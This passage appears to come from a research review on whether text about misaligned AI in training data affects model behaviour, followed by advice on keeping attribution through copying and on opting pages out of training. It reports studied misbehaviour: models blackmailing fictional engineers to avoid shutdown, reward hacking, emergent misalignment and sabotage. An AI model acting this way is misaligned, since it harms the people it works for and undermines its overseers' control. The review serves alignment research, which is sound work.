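The two models that received the misalignment text late in training did much worse. Their rates rose by at least 20 points on both sets of questions, which random guessing cannot explain. After post-training, they were still about 10 points above the baseline. Telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered their rates to about 42%, but the same instruction also lowered the baseline's rate to 34%. Misalignment text can therefore do lasting harm in this setup, although the results from the four main models alone suggest otherwise.

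Timing mattered more than quantity. The model trained on misalignment text only in midtraining received about 500 million tokens of it, less than a tenth of what the model trained on it throughout received. In the December draft, Tice and colleagues used an average of 87 misalignment documents per question, all in midtraining, and the rate rose by 20 points. They are puzzled that the model trained on the text throughout became noticeably less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents had not changed.

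The stage of training at which copies appear could matter more than their number. Most web copies would be spread through the main pretraining corpus, where the added text did the least harm. But developers often save text they consider high quality for the late stages. Some rewrites could end up there if an encyclopaedic style raises their quality scores, as it did in tests of educational filters.

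#### Filtering and good examples

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on matched questions and 18 on withheld ones, more than twice the increase from adding misalignment text throughout. This is the only comparison that tests text people had published. It can't show which text was responsible, though, because the filter was broad. Tice and colleagues designed it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of misalignment discussion and accepted many false alarms. It flagged, for example, a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. After post-training, the benefit of filtering shrank to 4 or 5 points.

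Adding good examples had the largest effect, and much of it remained after post-training, but the documents were close to the test. A commenter on the December post guessed that this closeness explained much of the result, since two collections of fiction about virtuous AI had worked less well. Tice and colleagues replied that the fiction also had perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI behaved. Both explanations could be right. The large improvement on withheld questions shows that the models did more than memorise particular scenarios, but those questions have the same format and many of the same themes.

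Better scores on this test did not make the models robust to further training on harmful advice. When Tice and colleagues trained the four main models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four began giving extreme answers on unrelated subjects, a problem called emergent misalignment. No pretraining condition consistently protected against it.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in artificial pretraining data, trained each model to behave well, and then retrained it to misbehave on a single task. For easy tasks, the share had little effect on how far the misbehaviour spread beyond that task. For hard tasks, the ratio of this spread to the change on the retrained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased. The examples showed misaligned behaviour itself, so the result may not apply to stories about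 AI.

### Whether post-training overrides the effect

The main objection to the hypothesis is that post-training shapes a model's behaviour far more than pretraining does. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defends this objection in detail in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a machine from science fiction. It expects post-training to matter even more as developers spend a larger share of their computing power on it, but concedes that nobody has shown that post-training's influence grows in line with computing power.

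The essay also discusses an Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Models trained on fake documents about Claude reward hacking did so more often themselves. Every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour sharply reduced the effect, although a slight increase remained in one condition. AI Futures Project adds that the documents came in a separate round of training, which made them more prominent than ordinary web text. The results for late text in *Alignment Pretraining* support this point.

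Alignment researchers have also made the objection on forums, using a simplified example. Suppose a language model can take on a good character or a bad one, and the odds favour the good one by 4 to 1. Text about dangerous AI cuts these odds to 1 to 1. If post-training then multiplies the odds by a million, they become a million to one instead of four million to one, a difference that hardly matters.

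In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the effect of post-training depended on where the model started, so no fixed multiplier fits the results. On matched questions, post-training multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by about 0.66 for the baseline, 0.36 for the model trained with misalignment text throughout, and 1.5 for the model trained with alignment text. Post-training was fairly weak in this experiment.

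Stronger post-training might still override the effects of pretraining. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they used no reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, although large developers now rely on it heavily. They also acknowledge that most of their safety examples dealt with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. They argue that starting with a well-aligned model could be useful even if post-training eventually produces the same scores, because a model that acquires bad goals early might learn to hide them during later training. Their experiments did not test this.

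#### Filtering as a remedy

The two sides largely agree that people should keep discussing AI risk. AI Futures Project calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean" and argues that if the effect proves serious, developers should clean their data or add stories about AI systems that behave well.

Filtering the training data also has drawbacks. A commenter on the December post argued that a model with no text about AI would lack most of what people have written about which AI actions are good or bad, and could draw the wrong lessons when it misbehaved during training. Tice and colleagues replied that they did not expect to recommend such filtering, because they worried that models would understand AI less well and be worse at helping with alignment research or advising policymakers. Adding examples of AI behaving well avoids these problems and worked better in their tests.

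### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026

The closest thing to a replication is the March 2026 OpenAI study by Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One version of the model trained on 230,000 documents about misaligned AI, another on 230,000 about aligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

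On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller than in the first study. Further from those questions, the pattern broke down:

- **Chat tests:** Both sets of documents gave scores as good as or better than no documents at all. The version trained on misaligned AI did best on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, while the version trained on aligned AI did best on a blackmail scenario.
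- **Agent tests:** In tests where the model carried out tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made alignment more salient to the model, which could have helped it learn good behaviour later. The researchers left out safety training, so lessons about safe behaviour do not explain why the gaps closed. This supports the objection that later training has the larger effect. OpenAI calls the results preliminary. It notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that the models may have recognised some scenarios as tests.

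Anthropic's findings suggest a larger role for pretraining. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary chats, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act alone. They argue that when Claude faced a situation its safety training did not cover, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave.

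They support this with two kinds of evidence. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour, even though they did not target the test scenarios. A large set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about those principles lasted through reinforcement learning.

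Kutasov and colleagues found that good examples help, as *Alignment Pretraining* did, but they did not test the effect of adding or removing stories about misaligned AI, so their results do not show that such stories caused the blackmail. They also found that training on a small set of chats in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas brought the rate of misbehaviour close to zero. Post-training on the right examples can apparently override pretraining, so web text probably has the most influence in situations that post-training did not cover.

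#### A hypothesis that lost its hedge

Anthropic's public summary made a stronger claim than the research did. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". Silicon Canals, one of the publications Brown Brothers Media bought, went further and reported science fiction as a proven cause. In a correction on 3 October 2026, it acknowledged this error and said the article had also overgeneralised the blackmail rates.

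### What follows for copied summaries

No experiment has isolated the effect of copies on a model's behaviour. The closest evidence suggests that ordinary copying of AI safety papers has little effect on a finished assistant, for three reasons.

*Alignment Pretraining* used 7.4 million misalignment documents, about 25 times the number of posts on the network of 18 machine-written sites described earlier, and almost none of those posts would be about AI. The documents averaged about 740 tokens, so it would take around 135 million of them to make up 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. This comparison assumes that the effect depends on the documents' share of the corpus. If a fixed number of documents is enough regardless of corpus size, large models would be easier to influence. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question.

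The content also differed, because the synthetic documents show an AI making a choice and explaining it, whereas a summary of a paper usually reports what researchers did. A distorted summary, such as the one on Intelligibberish, may be more like the synthetic documents than the paper itself is. No one has tested whether it would affect a model's behaviour more than an accurate summary would.

Copies of one paper are also less varied than the synthetic documents, which covered thousands of scenarios in many genres. Slocum and colleagues studied implanted facts and found that variety mattered most when a model had to apply a claim. If behaviour works the same way, ten rewrites of one paper would change what a model can repeat about AI risk more than how it acts.

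The exception that deserves the most attention is text used late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a few hundred million tokens at that stage did lasting harm, and late-stage datasets are much smaller than a full web crawl. A developer concerned about copied stories of dangerous AI can therefore start by looking for copy clusters in the midtraining data.

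## Publishing AI safety writing so that its source survives copying

An author can't stop other sites from copying a post, but can make its source and conditions harder to lose. No published study appears to have tested which methods work, for example by posting the same AI safety text in two layouts and comparing the copies. Researchers have tested some of the technical tools and, mostly with news, some of the ways information gets lost. The rest of the advice below is inferred from tracing copies of *Alignment Pretraining* and the 2022 survey of AI researchers.

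1. Name the authors, date and version inside the text.
2. Put each number in the same sentence as its condition.
3. State the main limit beside the main result.
4. Print a stable identifier, and set a canonical link to the original.
5. Publish corrections at the same address.

### Wording that is harder to separate

The edited reprints in the news study by Metales and colleagues lacked the credit line, the first line and the last 30% of the article, so a name that appeared only in those parts would be lost. Nobody has measured how often websites cut safety posts this way. Some news outlets also put their own opening above the copied text, so a name in the first paragraph may not survive either.

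Authors' names are better placed in a full sentence in the second or third paragraph, and in another beside the main result. Full sentences survive filters that delete lines without closing punctuation. Most papers say "we", and readers can't tell who that is once the byline is gone. Some copies draw only on the abstract, so at least one sentence there should give names. An article on gentic.news, which publishes AI-assisted reporting, gives only LessWrong's web address as its source and leaves the author field empty. If the body of the post had named the author, the site might still have left the name out, but any program that summarised the post would have had it in its input.

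The second step matters because rewrites tend to keep figures. In the median phi4 rewrite from the news study, 79% of the names, numbers and quotations also appeared in the original, but the prompt had asked the model to keep names and numbers. A rewrite can copy a figure correctly and still attach it to the wrong condition, as may have happened on lavx.hu. Lists such as "45%, 31%, 51% and 9% respectively" make this mistake easy, because skipping one item can match the later figures to the wrong conditions. Repeating the condition with each figure is safer. For a survey, the condition includes the wording of the question and the number of people who answered it.

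Limitations usually come near the end of a paper, so an edited reprint would cut them and a copy of the abstract would leave them out. The closest evidence for moving them earlier is that exaggeration in British press releases correlates with exaggeration in the related news stories, which suggests that copies follow the wording of their source.

One sentence can cover the first three steps:

The February 2026 version of *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, reports that a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action in 45% of two-option written scenarios before post-training. These scenarios did not test how the model would act in real tasks.

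This is clumsy, and a paper full of such sentences would be hard to read. One for each main result is probably enough.

### Identifiers, links and corrections

An identifier can survive in a copy that drops the authors' names, as the arXiv number did on ClawdBytes. It should appear as visible text, because a plain-text copy can lose the address behind a link. Forum authors can deposit a copy of a post in an archive that issues permanent identifiers and print the identifier with a version number.

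A canonical link is a tag in a page's code that shows search engines which address has the main version of a text. It is useful when a forum shows one post at several addresses. The Effective Altruism Forum, for example, has a separate address for bots, probably to keep automated traffic off the main site. It serves full posts and comments there instead of opting out of crawling. When one program extracted the text of a 2026 survey report from that address, the result had no title, author or date, so it didn't identify who the report's "we" were.

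Aggregator sites have little reason to add a canonical link to someone else's page. The tag is also unlikely to reach a model in training, because extraction programs usually drop tags in the page's head, the part of the code that browsers don't display. Structured metadata, such as machine-readable author and date fields, is also unlikely to reach a model, but it can still help search engines and developers who keep the full code or train models on text with web addresses attached.

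Most open training datasets use a single program to extract text from web pages. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of extractor can greatly change which pages pass the same filter, and that combining several extractors increased the text in one corpus by up to 71%. A forum editor can run a few posts through two or three extractors and check whether the names, dates and tables survive.

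Authors should publish corrections at the original address, because links in existing copies lead there. They should change the sentence itself and put the date and the old figure beside it. A separate footnote, like the one in the December post by Tice and colleagues, is easy to miss. The old figure also helps anyone tracing copies to recognise one that faithfully reproduces an earlier draft. Correcting the original does not change copies already on other sites or in a corpus.

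### Signed provenance for text

Signed provenance attaches a record of origin to a file, protected by a digital signature that lets software detect later changes. The best-known system comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Version 2.3 of its specification (C2PA, 2026) added support for embedding this record, called a manifest, in plain text.

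Version 2.4 followed in April 2026. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, from a company that sells signing services, describes three ways to attach a manifest:

- **Web pages:** a tag in the page's head contains the manifest or links to it.
- **Structured files, such as source code:** a block in a comment or at the top of the file contains the manifest or its address.
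- **Plain text:** invisible characters at the end of the text encode the manifest.

An extraction program will usually drop the tag in the head. The invisible characters are designed to survive copying and pasting, but an edited reprint that cuts the last 30% of the text removes them too. Even if they survive, changing one visible word breaks the match, because the manifest includes a hash of the visible text, according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library. A rewrite would normally have no manifest from the original.

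According to the same documentation, the specification recommends invisible characters only where no other method is feasible. Constable and Hadley point out in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (2026), a discussion paper for the committee behind the Unicode character standard, that the scheme breaks the standard's rules for these characters, although they expect little harm to search or display. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that information hidden in invisible characters was recovered from web posts and articles, but that only 20 of the 130 characters tested survived in a PDF.

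#### What a signature proves

A valid C2PA signature may show only which program signed the text, not who wrote it, because C2PA's default list of trusted signers has been meant for hardware and software since version 2.0. That version also removed a field for stating whether others may use a file for AI training.

A signature certifies that nobody has changed the record since signing, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, but it doesn't show that the record is true. That paper also describes attacks that replace a manifest with one containing different claims. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that people can easily remove provenance data, and that adding it to an old file can introduce false information. An aggregator site could therefore sign a rewrite as its own work and get a valid signature.

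The timestamp would be the most useful part of a C2PA record in a dispute over who published first. C2PA describes it in its implementation guidance as "proof of existence" at a given time. However, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that an attacker can replace a timestamp without detection, and that some checking tools accept revoked certificates. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

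Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence, and report that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Their examples are images, but the weaknesses in timestamps and certificates probably affect text too. For now, an arXiv date or a capture in a public web archive is simpler evidence of when a text appeared.

### Asking developers to leave a page out

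Some authors would prefer that models didn't train on certain posts at all, out of concern that posts about how people test and monitor AI systems could help a misaligned model avoid detection. *LessWrong feature request* proposes a box that authors could tick to opt a post out.

#### robots.txt

A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch some or all of its pages. For a single page, the server can send a similar request in a header called X-Robots-Tag. Both work only if the crawler cooperates. In a 2025 study of these tools, Liu, Luo and colleagues note that few measures are designed to resist a determined scraper with ample resources.

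The slides *Somesite I Used to Crawl* distinguish crawlers that collect training data, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, from those that fetch pages for an assistant or a search engine. A forum can therefore use robots.txt to block training crawlers and stay visible in search, at least for companies that respect the file. The forum would also have to list Common Crawl's separate crawler.

Few individuals use robots.txt. Of 182 artists in the study, 175 would use a tool to block AI crawlers, but only six had used robots.txt. Most had never heard of it, and some website services don't let customers edit it. Forum authors usually can't edit it either, so the forum's editors decide whether to block crawlers.

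#### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique series of characters that publishers add to a page to ask builders of training sets to leave the page out. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, introduced one in 2022 to keep its questions out of training data.

Forum users disagree about whether laboratories filter out text containing these strings. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 could reliably output the BIG-bench string. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports the same for Claude Opus 4.5 and several older models. Some text with the string must therefore have reached the models' training data. That doesn't prove the developers ignored the string, because a filter could miss a page that splits it or alters a character.

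According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company does not filter by canary string and instead removes text that contains benchmark questions. This also catches questions copied without the string. But an essay on AI risk usually has no benchmark questions, so adding a canary string to it would have no effect at Google if the policy still applies. Anthropic's case is unexplained, because its public statements suggest that it does use the strings.

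In the discussion of *LessWrong feature request*, one commenter worried that laboratories mostly ignore both methods and that an opt-out would encourage people to share things they would otherwise keep private. The post's author guessed that many laboratories try to filter by canary string and sometimes fail, and argued that the string is worth adding even if only one laboratory complies. Another participant cited a Cloudflare report that the search company Perplexity kept reading sites that had blocked its crawlers. None of this shows how often companies comply.

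Neither a robots.txt file nor a canary string controls copies on other sites. The full feature request is also on GreaterWrong, a separate site that displays LessWrong posts, and a robots.txt file on LessWrong would not cover that page. An edited reprint could lose a canary string, and a rewrite would probably not include one.

### Exclusion or open access

According to a commenter on *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training*, an author who needs models never to see a text must use something that would keep people out too, such as a private channel or perhaps a page for logged-in users. An AI with internet access can read a public page even if robots.txt disallows it. If the author would just prefer that models didn't train on the text, an imperfect filter may be good enough. The post also mentions a drawback of blocking whole forums: it would be "a shame for AIs to know none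 of the content".

Copies add another drawback. Suppose that in the earlier cluster of one original, two reprints and ten rewrites, the original and reprints name the authors but the rewrites don't. The next table assumes that developers honour every request and use no other filter. The last row also assumes, for illustration, that naming the authors in the text would result in half the rewrites keeping their names.

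| What the author does | Texts in training | Texts that name the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the original open | 13 | 3 |
| Excludes it, and the reprints lose the marker | 12 | 2 |
| Excludes it, and the reprints keep the marker | 10 | 0 |
| Leaves it open, with the authors named in the text | 13 | 8 |

Even when the marker works perfectly, ten texts about the finding remain, and none names the finding's authors. Any mistakes in the rewrites also go uncorrected because the original is no longer there. If the original is left open, it can help counter those mistakes, and deduplication can keep an attributed version.

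Open access therefore seems better for findings, surveys and arguments. Exclusion makes more sense for test questions, transcripts of misbehaving models and detailed methods for evading monitors, because even a faithful copy of these in the training data could do harm. An author can put that material behind a login and publish the main finding openly, with names, conditions and limits in the text. This division is a judgement, since nobody has measured how often copies of excluded posts reach a training corpus.
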